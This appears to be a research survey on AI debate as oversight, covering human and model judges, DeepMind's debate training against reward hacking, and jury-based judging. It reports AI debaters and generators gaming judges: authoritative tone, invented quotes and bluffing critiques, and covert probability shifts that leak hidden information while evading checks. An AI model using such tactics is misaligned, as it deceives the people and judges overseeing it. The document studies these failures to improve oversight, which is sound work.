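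The main danger in consultancy was a persuasive consultant assigned the wrong answer. In the study's pooled figures, judges were right about 84 per cent of the time when the consultant was right and 37 per cent when the consultant was wrong. Half of the judges who started with the right answer and then heard a consultant argue against it changed their minds. Debate protected correct beliefs better. Among judges who were right at first but had little confidence, 11.8 per cent were wrong after a debate and 40.7 per cent after a consultancy. Debate was less effective at changing firm mistaken beliefs. Only a third of judges who were confidently wrong changed their answer after a debate, slightly fewer than after a consultancy, though this difference was not significant.

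The study's design also gave debate an advantage. The researchers ran the consultancies first, then chose 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained themselves well. These judges were only slightly more accurate before the debates than the full group had been before the consultancies, so they probably did not know much more about COVID-19. But they had now had practice, and they may have been better at using what the advisers told them, which could explain part of the ten-point gap.

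Rahman and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge in place of the human judges, using personas based on their backgrounds and beliefs. With a persona, it was right in 78.5 per cent of debates when the debaters knew those details and 77.3 per cent when they did not, compared with 69.8 per cent without a persona. But its verdicts matched the human judges' in only about two-thirds of debates, no more often than without a persona.

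Another test used 184 claims about climate change, with language models as the only judges. As with COVID-19, a consultant who argued for the wrong answer sharply reduced accuracy, while accuracy under debate was more stable. GPT-4o's verdicts also depended on which debater spoke first. About 80 per cent of the claims were true, so a judge could have reached that accuracy by calling every claim true. The test provides little evidence about how people with strong views on the climate would respond.

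The human judges' accuracy suggests that an opponent can partly make up for missing verification. If one side cites a dubious page, the other can cite a better one or explain what is wrong with it. The judge must then decide which to believe, perhaps based on the publisher's reputation or how well the evidence fits together. Three in ten verdicts were still wrong, even though experts had settled the claims by reading the scientific literature.

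### Reaching the right verdict and still being misled

All these experiments count a debate as a success if the judge picks the right answer, but a judge who does so can still be misled about something else. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), by researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, gives the example of a debate over whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can prove that it is, while choosing evidence that suggests its maintenance was neglected. The judge was never asked about maintenance, and the suggestion might be unfair.

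An opponent gains by changing the verdict, so it has little reason to object to the hint about maintenance, which does not affect whether the bridge is safe.

The CSIRO researchers model this by giving the debater two goals. Its task objective is to win the debate, and its latent objective is to affect the judge in some other way, such as by conveying information about a separate question. The debater pursues the latent objective as far as it can while keeping its chance of winning above a set level. If many different arguments would win, it can choose among them for reasons unrelated to the debate.

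They apply the model to a form of cross-examination in which a debater states the probability of each step in a computation. Suppose the hidden fact is either +1 or −1, say neglect or no neglect. The debater estimates each probability honestly, then shifts it up by a small amount Δ if the fact is +1, or down by Δ if it is −1. Each shift looks like ordinary estimation error, but over many steps the consistent direction of the shifts reveals the fact.

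The first theorem shows that if the bias Δ is below 1/(16*d*), the debater's chance of winning stays within about 1.5 percentage points of the probability that the original computation accepts the claim. Here *d* is at least 150 and is larger for computations that are more sensitive to small errors. Another theorem shows that the information revealed grows at least in proportion to Δ² × *T*, where *T* is the number of steps in the debate, until the transcript has revealed a fixed share of the hidden fact.

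These quantities are tiny in a short debate. Even with the smallest possible *d*, the permitted bias is less than 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points. At that bias, Δ² × *T* reaches 1 only after nearly six million steps. The theorem omits a constant factor, so this is only a rough guide, but the effect seems to matter mainly for very long computations. A debater writing in ordinary language has much more freedom, and could give a hint about maintenance in a single sentence by choosing which true facts to mention. That kind of framing is the more familiar way to mislead someone with the truth, but the theorems do not measure it.

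They also measure information rather than deception. In the model, the debater signals the true hidden fact, so a judge who decoded the signal would learn something true. That could still be harmful if the information was confidential or was meant to influence a later decision. To study false beliefs, the researchers suggest measuring how close the judge's opinion comes to the one the debater wants, but they prove nothing about this version.

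The proposed remedy lets the opponent object not only to a single probability but also to a drift in one direction across the debater's figures over the last *W* steps. The judge compares those figures with trusted estimates and averages the differences, keeping their signs so that random errors tend to cancel out and a steady bias remains. The smallest bias the opponent can catch shrinks in proportion to 1/√*W*. With a window of 256 steps, the opponent can catch a steady bias of 1/(16*d*), the size at which the chance of winning is no longer guaranteed to stay nearly unchanged.

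With this rule, an honest debater defending a true claim still wins at least 60 per cent of the time, down from at least two-thirds under the original protocol. A debater whose steady bias is large enough to detect within the window wins less than 1 per cent of the time. The rule makes more work for the judge, who may have to check a whole window of steps instead of one.

The researchers claim only that this limits the strategy they studied. A debater could presumably avoid detection by shifting its figures up and down in a prearranged pattern so that the shifts average zero. The check also needs a trusted estimate for every step in the window. In the bridge debate, the judge would need to know how often an impartial witness would have mentioned maintenance, and no source text or expert label provides that figure.

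## Word limits and rebuttals in Google DeepMind's debate training

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026, a Google DeepMind team trained debaters on the judge's verdicts, which the experiments on programs, puzzles and claims about COVID-19 had not done. The team included Zachary Kenton, first author of the 2024 study of weak judges. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, works like RLHF but uses an AI judge. Training with an opponent greatly reduced judge hacking, but only after the team limited how much the opponent could write.

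### A generator, a critic and a fixed judge

The debates concern mathematics problems like those in American school competitions. One model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, plays both debaters. The generator reasons in private and then writes out a solution, and the critic reads the solution and argues that the answer is wrong. The judge, a smaller model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads the problem, the solution and the critique, then decides whether the final answer is correct. The judge stays the same throughout training. On its own, it solves about 67 per cent of the held-out test problems. The generator starts slightly below that level but soon overtakes it.

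The judge votes eight times on each debate, and the generator's reward is the share of votes it wins. If the generator wins six votes, it receives 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. Averaging the votes reduces chance variation, but repeated votes from one model are a poor substitute for a panel of different judges.

The team compared debate with two other ways of training the generator. In one, the same judge read the solution with no critique. In the other, an answer key replaced the judge, which shows roughly how well this model could do with perfect rewards. In the judged runs, the team used the answer key only to measure the results.

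In a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the team explains that it would keep only the generator's first solution when deploying the model. The critic is there to make the training reward more accurate, so the team accepts that the critic may argue unfairly, or even lie, as long as the generator learns to give correct answers.

### How the team measured judge hacking

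The generator's reward can rise because its solutions improve or because the judge accepts more wrong ones. To tell these apart, the team tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely the judge's verdicts match the answer key:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts and TN the number of wrong ones it rejects. FP is the number of wrong solutions it accepts and FN the number of correct ones it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness scores about 0.

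In an invented example, 75 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 70 of those and 5 of the wrong ones, giving it an MCC of 0.73. Later in training, 75 are still correct, but the judge accepts 74 of them and 20 of the wrong ones. The share of accepted solutions has risen from 75 to 94 per cent, although the generator is no better at mathematics. The judge's MCC has fallen to 0.34. Its accuracy has fallen only from 90 to 79 per cent, which makes its decline look smaller.

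The team defines reward hacking as a fall in this correlation during training. The definition also covers a critic that persuades the judge to reject correct solutions. But the correlation could fall without reward hacking if the generator stopped making obvious mistakes and the remaining ones were harder to spot. The evidence of hacking is strongest when the correlation and the generator's accuracy both fall while its reward rises.

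### Accuracy after the peak

Without a critic, the generator's accuracy on the held-back problems peaked at 72.6 per cent and then declined, while its reward kept rising and the judge's correlation with the truth steadily fell. With a critic, accuracy rose more slowly, reached 74.7 per cent and stayed near that level, and that correlation lasted much longer. With the answer key, accuracy peaked at 77.3 per cent and levelled off. Debate therefore recovered about 2.1 of the 4.7 percentage points (45 per cent) that the generator lost by learning from an AI judge.

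A gain of two points is small, and the team considers what happens to accuracy after the peak more important. Developers without an answer key cannot see when accuracy starts to fall, so they cannot stop training at the peak. The team calculates a 99.9 per cent probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledges that this figure is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The comparison uses four debate runs and three runs without a critic, and there was only one run with the answer key.

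Slower training may explain some of the stability. For debate, the team cut the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model, to a quarter of its usual value. About half of each batch trained the generator, and the rest trained the critic. After the same number of steps, the generator had therefore faced less pressure to exploit the judge than a generator trained without a critic. Running the training without a critic at the same slow pace would show how much this matters.

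Transcripts show that, without an opponent, the generator learned to adopt an authoritative tone, rely on unjustified shortcuts and sometimes declare the problem flawed. By 30 per cent of the way through training, it wrote about 90 per cent of its solutions as though the judge or a critic had already approved them. The judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

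In one problem, a boss adds nine numbered letters to the top of a secretary's pile in order during the day, and the secretary types whichever letter is on top. At lunch, the secretary mentions having typed letter 8. The task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The generator answered 128, reasoning that each of the first seven letters may or may not remain. It assumed that letter 9 would always come first after lunch, but the secretary may already have typed it, or it may arrive later in the afternoon. The correct answer is 704. The judge accepted the generator's solution, much of which consisted of assurances that the reasoning was sound.

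Tricks like these spread easily because the same one can work on many problems, while mathematical skill is more specific. When the team trained on only a fifth of the data, the generator that learned from the answer key did noticeably worse on new problems, but the reward from the AI judge carried over better. So a model might learn a habit it uses everywhere from even a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool.

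### Why word limits decided the outcome

In early runs without a word limit, the critic's replies grew much longer and it soon won almost every debate. The judge favoured longer arguments, a bias that people can share. The generator's accuracy collapsed, since a generator that loses whatever it writes gets no useful information about which of its solutions are better.

The critic also sees the solution before it writes, so it can choose an objection to suit, while the generator has to write a solution that will withstand any objection. The team concludes that, with current models and protocols, debate training will lead to judge hacking unless the rules restrict the players.

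Limiting each critique to 50, 100 or 150 words worked, with a penalty that grew the further a critique went over the limit. The limit applied only to what the judge could see, so the critic could still reason in private at any length. Runs with all three limits reached similar accuracy. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate, though the generator's accuracy stayed stable. The team didn't test any limits above 150 words, only removing the limit entirely, so it is unknown how long critiques can get before the balance between critic and generator is lost. That length would presumably differ for a judge more or less impressed by long critiques.

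A short critique can be enough when the error is specific. In one debate, the generator had to find the smallest possible value of an expression. It derived a lower bound for a related quantity and assumed the quantity could reach it. The critic replied that at this bound a certain equation has only one real root, while the problem needs three positive ones. The judge worked through the algebra, found the critic was right and rejected the solution. The critic's objection resembles the testable ones in the debates about computer programs.

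The limits did not make the critic honest. Its standard instructions were to confirm correct solutions and raise only errors that mattered. It often conceded early in training but rarely did later. A version instructed to attack the solution as strongly as possible ended up behaving the same way. Both critics pointed out real gaps and also quibbled about ambiguous wording, which won them the occasional vote but seldom a majority. In this experiment, the reward determined the critic's behaviour and the instructions made little difference.

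When the Google DeepMind team instructed the generator to give wrong answers that would deceive the judge, training gradually taught it to ignore the instruction and solve the problem, apparently because a correct solution was an easier way to win. The team calls this a mild test, because a prompt is much easier to override than a deceptive habit the model has already learned.

A word limit also restricts useful explanation. A critic may need several paragraphs to show why a subtle step fails, and without them the judge may accept a wrong answer. The judge also has to assess the final answer rather than the reasoning, so even after finding a gap in the reasoning, it may need to solve the problem itself to know whether the answer is wrong. A 100-word critique leaves little room to help with that.

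The judge may be as much of an obstacle as the word limit. In a separate experiment, the team used the answer key to train critics on solutions from a fixed model. A critic rewarded for labelling solutions correctly learned to do so reasonably well, but one rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict improved only slowly. The team suspects that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge tended to stick to its initial assessment.

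The team also tried restricting the generator instead of the critic. In a version without a critic, the generator had to present its solution as short numbered steps so that the judge could check them one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than with free text and then fell faster. The team thinks the format took effort away from the mathematics. OpenAI's rules also broke arguments into short claims, but they let an opponent choose which claim to attack. No opponent tested the numbered steps, so this result provides little evidence about structured debate.

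### A critic that did learn to exploit the judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compares its results with a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, who also trained debaters on mathematics problems with a weaker judge. Their generator became more accurate, but judge hacking got worse because their critic learned to win with spurious objections.

Those two results are compatible because a generator can still learn from a judge who rejects too many solutions, as long as correct solutions win more often than wrong ones. The DeepMind team saw a similar pattern when it weakened its judge and instructed the critic to mislead. The critic kept inventing errors and the judge's verdicts got worse, yet the generator improved about as much as it did with an ordinary critic.

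The DeepMind team attributes the difference between the two studies largely to their starting points. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, which their model could mostly solve and judge correctly before training. The DeepMind team thinks this is why they handicapped the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens, or several hundred words. DeepMind's debaters still had a lot to learn about solving problems and finding errors. Debaters with little mathematics left to learn may find persuasion the easiest way to win more often.

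The rules of the game are another possible explanation. A critic that is rewarded for every rejection has no reason to concede, and if it speaks last, nobody can expose a false objection. The DeepMind critic had both advantages in the main experiment, though its short word limit may have reduced their effect. Nobody has run the two set-ups with the same problems, models and limits, so it is hard to say which difference mattered most.

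### When a rebuttal helps

In the three-turn version of the DeepMind debate, the generator replies to the critique, so the critic no longer has the last word. The reply has its own word limit, and the judge reads all three turns. In early tests with the ordinary judge, three turns showed no advantage over two, because the judge's verdicts were already reliable.

The team then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than fifty words. The judge could no longer solve most problems on its own and had to rely on the debaters. Its correlation with the truth now held up best with a critique and a rebuttal, less well with a critique alone, and worst with neither. The generator's accuracy followed the same order. With the rebuttal, the weakened judge trained a generator nearly as accurate as the one the ordinary judge had trained using two turns.

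The arguments were poor. In the two-turn version, the critic learned to bluff, often by inventing quotes from the solution or falsely claiming that the generator had misread the problem, and the weakened judge was easily swayed. In the three-turn version, the generator responded with capital letters, bold type and accusations of its own, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematical details. The team calls this a tentative point in favour of extra turns, and says that neither side behaved as the team had hoped. The quote-checking software from the short-story debates could have caught the invented quotes, since the solution was available to search.

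This result seems to conflict with *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, in which removing rebuttals made no measurable difference to the judges' scores. But the critics in that study had not been trained against the judge and rarely invented faults, so rebuttals had little to correct. The study makes no claim about the value of rebuttals in training. Rebuttals are probably most useful when the critic has learned to bluff and the judge cannot check its claims.

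### Whether the critic needs training

Training two debaters together is slow and hard to balance, so a critic that needed no training would be convenient. *debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026), by Gould and colleagues, tested this idea by using best-of-N selection instead of training. The researchers generated 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. They could then optimize each debater separately by selecting the solutions, critiques or rebuttals that did best with the judge. The debaters in the main tests were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the judge was a smaller open model.

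On programming problems, choosing the solutions the judge preferred lowered accuracy when there was no critic. With a critique, it raised accuracy, and adding a rebuttal raised it further. Rebuttals also helped on visual puzzles but reduced accuracy on formal mathematical proofs. The extra text did not fully explain the gains. Debate still did better on the programs and puzzles, though not on the proofs, than a lone generator given as much space for reasoning as the longest debate used.

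On average, an ordinary critique from a suitably instructed model did about as well as the best of ten. In the DeepMind team's early training runs, however, fixed critics gave no better results than having no critic. One possible reason is that a generator in a long training run has time to learn a fixed critic's weaknesses, while choosing the best of twenty solutions applies much less optimisation pressure.

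Gould and colleagues do not consider the question settled. Their main tests used only 28 problems, and their method could miss small benefits from a better critic. The judge scored each debate with a single word and no reasoning. The debaters could not reason privately either, so critics sometimes gave the judge reason to distrust them by listing several mistaken objections before reaching a real one.

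### What sets the pace of judge hacking

The DeepMind team argues that judge hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model being trained. Its comparison cannot show whether the gap in strength is the cause, because weakening the judge also made it less reliable. In October, Wang (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* by training small models against different judges, with no critic.

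In an earlier experiment, Zhou trained models on school arithmetic problems using the models' own verdicts. The share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72 to 94 per cent, but the share that were correct stayed at 20 per cent.

Wang used the same kind of problem, with two small models as generators and judges from several model families. The 12 generator-judge pairings let him compare similar gaps with different judges. He measured each judge's initial quality by how often it scored a correct answer above a wrong one, and hacking by how far the judge had moved towards accepting every wrong answer. For instance, a judge that went from accepting 16 per cent of wrong answers to accepting 47 per cent had moved about 37 per cent of the way.

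In one planned comparison, a larger lead over the generator did not help the judge resist for longer. The judge with the larger lead reached the halfway mark after about 26 training steps, while a better judge with a smaller lead took about 90. Across the 12 pairings, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start tended to end up less deeply fooled (a correlation of −0.69). Within each family, the larger judge did better. But judges of similar size from different families ended up anywhere from 37 to 85 per cent of the way to accepting every wrong answer, so size alone is a poor guide to how well a judge will resist.

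The wrong answers looked ordinary. In one, the generator correctly calculated that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. One of the strongest judges in the study accepted this answer. A critic could point out the error in a few words, but Wang did not test whether that would help.

Wang acknowledges that twelve pairings are too few to confidently separate the judge's quality from the gap. The judges gave one-word verdicts without reasoning, and only one judge was smaller than the generator it assessed. That judge solved the problems about as well as the generator, so the study barely tests the case debate is meant for, where the judge is clearly weaker. Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model, wrote the code, ran the analyses and drafted the paper under Wang's direction, and Wang checked the results.

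The study suggests testing a judge on known right and wrong answers before using it for training. Wang tried to predict how well three further judges would hold up. Ranking them by their initial ability to tell right answers from wrong ones gave the correct order, but a random ranking would be correct one time in six.

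## Why adding judges can reduce or multiply errors

Google DeepMind's judge voted eight times on each debate, but all eight votes came from the same model and shared its bias towards long critiques. A panel of different judges might catch what one judge misses. In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, a seminar talk at Cambridge, Voudouris (2026) proposed "debate-by-jury", in which several people judge the same debate, as a partial remedy. Debaters can steer an argument towards points on which a judge is prone to err, and a jury helps if its members' errors are relatively uncorrelated. If the jurors share a bias, combining their verdicts can amplify the error.

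Voudouris, Witte and Akata make the case at greater length in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). In recursive protocols, such as OpenAI's, each round narrows the debate to a smaller claim. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Voudouris and colleagues show that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win, and they argue on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could reduce this danger.

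### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical case for a panel goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785. Suppose that *n* judges vote on a question with two possible answers, that *n* is odd, and that each judge is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The majority is then right with probability

P(*n*, *p*) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), summed from *k* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *k* = *n*.

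C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* judges out of *n*, so each term is the chance that exactly *k* judges are right. With seven judges who are each right 60 per cent of the time, the chances that exactly four, five, six or seven are right come to 0.290, 0.261, 0.131 and 0.028. They add up to 0.71, so the majority is right 71 per cent of the time. With 101 such judges, the figure is about 98 per cent.

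A majority vote exaggerates whatever tendency the judges already have, so adding judges who are usually wrong makes a wrong verdict more likely. By the same formula, if each of the seven judges is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right 29 per cent of the time. With 101 such judges, the figure falls to about 2 per cent. *Violations of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* gives the general result that the chance of a wrong verdict approaches 1 as the jury grows, whenever *p* is below one half.

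In practice, *p* differs from claim to claim. Judges who are right 60 per cent of the time overall may be nearly always right about some claims and usually wrong about others. An average over many claims doesn't show whether a panel will make the verdict on a particular claim more or less likely to be right.

### When a debater can choose the claim

Suppose that on nine in ten debated claims, each judge has an 80 per cent chance of being right. On the remaining tenth, the chance is only 40 per cent, because the method that feels like common sense gives the wrong answer, as counting sound bolts does in the footbridge dispute. Within each group of claims, the judges' errors are independent.

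A single judge is right on 80 per cent of ordinary claims, which make up nine-tenths of the total, and on 40 per cent of the rest, or 76 per cent overall. A panel of seven is right on 97 per cent of the ordinary claims and 29 per cent of the rest, or about 90 per cent overall. Anyone who tested both on a random sample would choose the panel, even though it does worse than a single judge on a tenth of the claims.

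If a dishonest debater can always steer the argument to a claim of the tenth kind, a single judge is right 40 per cent of the time and the panel 29 per cent. The panel then makes more errors than a single judge, although it removed more than half of the errors in the random test.

Few debaters could steer every debate to the tenth kind of claim. In this example, the panel remains more accurate than a single judge as long as no more than about 60 per cent of debates end on such a claim. If the dishonest debater steers half of all debates there and the rest end on random claims, the panel is right 59 per cent of the time and the single judge 58 per cent, a gain that hardly justifies six extra judges.

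The dishonest debater also gains more from steering the debate towards the tenth kind of claim when it faces a panel. In front of one judge, it wins 20 per cent of debates on ordinary claims and 60 per cent on the tenth kind, a gap of 40 percentage points. In front of seven, it wins 3 per cent and 71 per cent, a gap of 68 points. A debater trained on the panel's verdicts would therefore have a stronger incentive to look for the judges' common weakness.

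How easily a debater can steer the debate depends on the format. OpenAI's 2019 rules, which let the dishonest debater choose the debate's path, are the worst arrangement for a panel whose judges share a weakness. The later rules let an honest debater steer the debate back, while in prover-estimator debate the prover steers. Adding judges does not change who controls the path in any of these formats.

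### Random errors and systematic errors

UK AISI states a similar concern formally. It considers the assumption that a person is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions from some distribution, without anyone knowing which ones. In the example above, a panel of seven lowers ε from 24 per cent to 10 per cent. A much larger panel would hardly lower it further, because it would still be wrong almost every time on the tenth kind of claim, even though its errors on ordinary claims would disappear.

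Adding judges reduces random errors but makes systematic ones more consistent. If random errors average out during training anyway, as Buhl and colleagues expect, much of the extra judging time goes to the less dangerous problem. That time can still be useful, since Google DeepMind's critic models may have failed to learn from noisy verdicts. But when judges share an error, more consistent verdicts can also teach debaters the wrong behaviour more efficiently.

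UK AISI's sketch of a solution changes the rules of the debate but not the judge. One debater tries to prove a claim, and the opponent is allowed to tamper with some of the judge's answers. An argument that survives this does not depend on those answers being right. This resembles the stability condition in prover-estimator debate, and would presumably exclude delicate arguments for the same reason.

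### Judges with different blind spots

A panel resists manipulation better if its judges are weak on different claims. With the same numbers as before, suppose each of the seven judges is right only 40 per cent of the time on a different kind of claim. Whichever kind the debater chooses, it faces at most one weak judge, and the other six are right 80 per cent of the time. The panel's accuracy never falls below 93 per cent, whereas a debater facing one of these judges alone could reduce accuracy to 40 per cent.

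Most real panels would fall in between. The figures below, from the same invented example, show the panel's accuracy when the debater steers the argument to a claim on which some of the seven judges are weak.

| Judges who are weak on the claim | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel is right (%) | 97 | 93 | 88 | 79 | 66 | 53 | 40 | 29 |

A panel of seven judges can tolerate a good deal of overlap in their weaknesses. If four share a weakness, the panel still does much better than any one of those four would alone. If six share it, the one sound judge only brings the panel back to 40 per cent, the same as a single weak judge.

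These figures assume that a debater can exploit only one weakness at a time, but a long speech full of technical terms might mislead one judge by its length and another by its jargon. Judges with different weaknesses could then all choose the wrong answer. A strict word limit makes it harder to combine tactics in this way, which is a reason to use panels and structured formats together.

Some human weaknesses vary more from person to person than others do. UK AISI lists idiosyncratic priors, limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots among the sources of systematic error in human supervision. A panel helps most with idiosyncratic priors, because people who start from different beliefs tend to be wrong in different directions. It probably helps least with limited attention, since a transcript that tires one reader will tire most of them. The participants in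 Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments also seem to have shared a weakness, because speakers who made more factual claims persuaded them more.

### How to measure correlated errors

Error correlation measures how far judges are wrong on the same cases. Suppose that two judges each make errors at a rate ε. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on ε² of the cases. The error correlation ρ (rho) is the excess over that figure, scaled so that it equals 1 when they always err together:

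ρ = (share of cases where both are wrong − ε²) / (ε × (1 − ε)).

If two judges are each wrong 40 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 16 per cent of cases. This rises to 28 per cent if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to 40 per cent if the correlation is 1.

Condorcet's formula can be adjusted for this. The adjusted version, called the beta-binomial, lets questions differ in difficulty. Each question has its own chance *q* that a judge will get it right, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The distribution has mean *p* and two parameters:

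α = *p* × (1/ρ − 1) and β = (1 − *p*) × (1/ρ − 1).

When ρ is small, *q* stays close to *p* on every question. When ρ is large, *q* is near 0 or 1 on most questions, so almost all judges get them wrong or almost all get them right. The chance that exactly *k* of *n* judges are right becomes C(*n*, *k*) × B(*k* + α, *n* − *k* + β) / B(α, β), where B is the beta function. As before, adding the terms for a majority gives the panel's accuracy.

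If seven judges are each right 60 per cent of the time and judge independently, their majority verdict is right 71 per cent of the time. This drops to 64 per cent if the correlation between judges is 0.2, 61 per cent if it is 0.5, and 60 per cent, the same as one judge, if it is 0.95. If each judge is right 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right 29 per cent of the time when they judge independently, and 36, 39 and 40 per cent of the time at the same three correlations.

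Correlation between judges' errors brings a panel's accuracy closer to that of a single judge, whether the panel would otherwise be better or worse. It reduces the benefit of extra judges but does not, in itself, make the panel worse than one judge. A panel does worse than a single judge when most of its members are individually likely to be wrong about the claim. A shared bias can make them likely to be wrong, and so multiply errors even when the judges vote in isolation.

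In the steering example, the judges' errors have a correlation of only about 0.08 over random claims, all of it from the tenth kind of claim. Most people would call such a panel nearly independent. Within the tenth kind, the correlation is zero, yet the panel does worst there. A low correlation measured on a random sample therefore doesn't guarantee that the panel will resist a debater who chooses the claims.

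### What audits of model panels found

Most measurements of correlated errors come from panels of language models that grade answers without a debate. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) asked models which of two answers was better and compared their verdicts with existing labels. The judges came from the Qwen3 and MiniMax families, with two other models for comparison. One of the four benchmarks, LLMBar, contains 419 adversarial pairs.

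Some juries consisted of one model asked the same question several times, with enough randomness in its output for the votes to differ. On LLMBar, the error correlation within these juries was between 0.94 and 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and between 0.66 and 0.71 for the MiniMax models. Two votes disagree on at most 2.5 per cent of questions at a correlation of 0.95, and on at most 15 per cent at 0.7.

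The smallest Qwen3 model was right on 46.3 per cent of the pairs with one vote, 47.5 per cent with three and 48.2 per cent with five, a total gain of about eight questions. Because the model did worse than a coin toss, Condorcet's formula predicts that accuracy would have fallen to about 43 per cent with five independent votes. Correlation between the votes prevented that fall.

Across all single-model juries, predictions that assumed independence were typically off by 7.8 percentage points on LLMBar and 9.3 on PandaLM, a second benchmark. Predictions from the beta-binomial formula were typically off by only 0.8 and 0.4 points, and always by less than 2. A tester who has measured ρ on a small jury could therefore predict fairly well how little a larger one would add.

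High correlations are unsurprising when every vote comes from the same model. Yang and colleagues also combined different models, but these mixed juries still did worse than independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have. They do not report a correlation for the mixed juries, so the size of the problem there is less clear. They gave every model the same prompt and did not test whether different instructions would have made the errors less correlated.

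A panel can cancel some shared biases more easily than others. The strongest MiniMax judge on PandaLM changed 14.7 per cent of its LLMBar verdicts when the two answers swapped places. A panel can cancel this position bias by showing half its members the answers in reverse order, even if every member is the same model. Reversing the order doesn't cancel a preference for longer answers, because it doesn't change their length.

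*SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models as judges of whether answers were correct. It formed all ten possible juries of three from the five best judges. The best jury was right 89.61 per cent of the time, compared with 89.55 per cent for the best single judge, Phi-4. The jury needed three times as much computation for a gain of 0.06 percentage points.

*SLMJury* gives a formula that helps to explain why. With *K* judges, an error rate of ε and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the panel's share of wrong votes is

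(1/*K*) × ε × (1 − ε) × [1 + (*K* − 1) × ρ].

Dividing *K* by the expression in square brackets gives the number of independent judges that would produce the same variance. Seven judges with a correlation of 0.7 are equivalent to 1.3 independent ones, and seven with a correlation of 0.95 are equivalent to 1.04. This number cannot exceed 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.7 even a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than 1.5 independent ones.

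### Different designs, similar mistakes

The obvious response is to choose judges that work in different ways. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared "decision models", which return only a probability for each permitted answer, with ordinary language models, which explain their verdicts. The judges applied fixed criteria to essays, chemistry answers, chatbot replies and other texts, in 5,003 judgements for which human ratings already existed.

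The decision models and language models made much the same mistakes as judges. When the decision model Jev was wrong and at its most confident, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0 per cent of the time, against the 50.3 per cent expected if their errors were independent. For a second decision model, the figures were 86.5 and 47.9 per cent. Sending the cases a decision model was unsure about to a language model improved on the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even with cut-offs chosen afterwards to give the best result.

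Part of this overlap may not be error. A verdict counted as wrong if it differed from the human ratings. On six of the seven sets of texts that used graded scales, Jev and all the language models gave lower marks on average than people did. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that unstated rating conventions could produce this pattern. The models may share a stricter standard. A shared standard would matter less in a debate with a definite right answer, but these data don't show how much of the overlap would remain.

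Accurate judges may still make the same mistakes as one another. Rao and Callison-Burch cite Kim and colleagues' 2025 study of more than 350 models, in which the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. They also cite work by Verga and colleagues in which juries of smaller models from different companies reduced bias. People assembling a panel may therefore have to choose between the most accurate judges and the most varied ones.

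A panel of people might be more varied than a panel of models. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that AI systems' outputs may be more correlated than people's because the systems share weights, data and training processes. People drawn from one profession or one online marketplace could have the same problem on a smaller scale. The paper also warns that, under optimisation pressure, the mistakes that remain are the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. It is about AI systems doing safety research, but this warning applies to judging as well.

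### Discussion before the vote

Judges can also talk to each other before they vote. Language model researchers often call this "multi-agent debate", which is confusing because the participants are judges trying to agree, not debaters assigned to opposing answers. Discussion lets an engineer explain the bolts to the rest of the footbridge panel. But it also removes the independence that Condorcet's theorem relies on, because a confident mistake can spread from one judge to another.

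In *SLMJury*, discussion lowered accuracy. The best discussing group was right 87.04 per cent of the time, while its strongest member scored 87.81 per cent alone. The best group that mixed different kinds of model scored 84.52 per cent, 3.29 points below its strongest member. These results cover only one discussion protocol and yes-or-no verdicts on correctness, and *SLMJury* notes that other rules for combining verdicts might do better.

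Yang and colleagues saw large gains when they paired a weak judge with a strong one for up to three rounds of rebuttal. When they paired the smallest Qwen3 model with GLM-5.1, the best judge on LLMBar, the accuracy of the joint verdicts rose by 31.7 points between the end of the first round and the end of the debate. A somewhat larger Qwen3 model paired with GLM-5.1 reached 89.7 per cent, but GLM-5.1 scored 90.0 per cent alone, so adding the weaker judge did not improve on its accuracy.

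Even the gains are doubtful, because some of the apparent improvement could come from judges whose first verdict the software misread. When the software could not read a judge's first verdict, it recorded a vote for answer A, and when it could not read a later one, it kept the previous vote. It saved neither the original replies nor a count of these failures. Yang and colleagues say the shifts cannot be credited to discussion.

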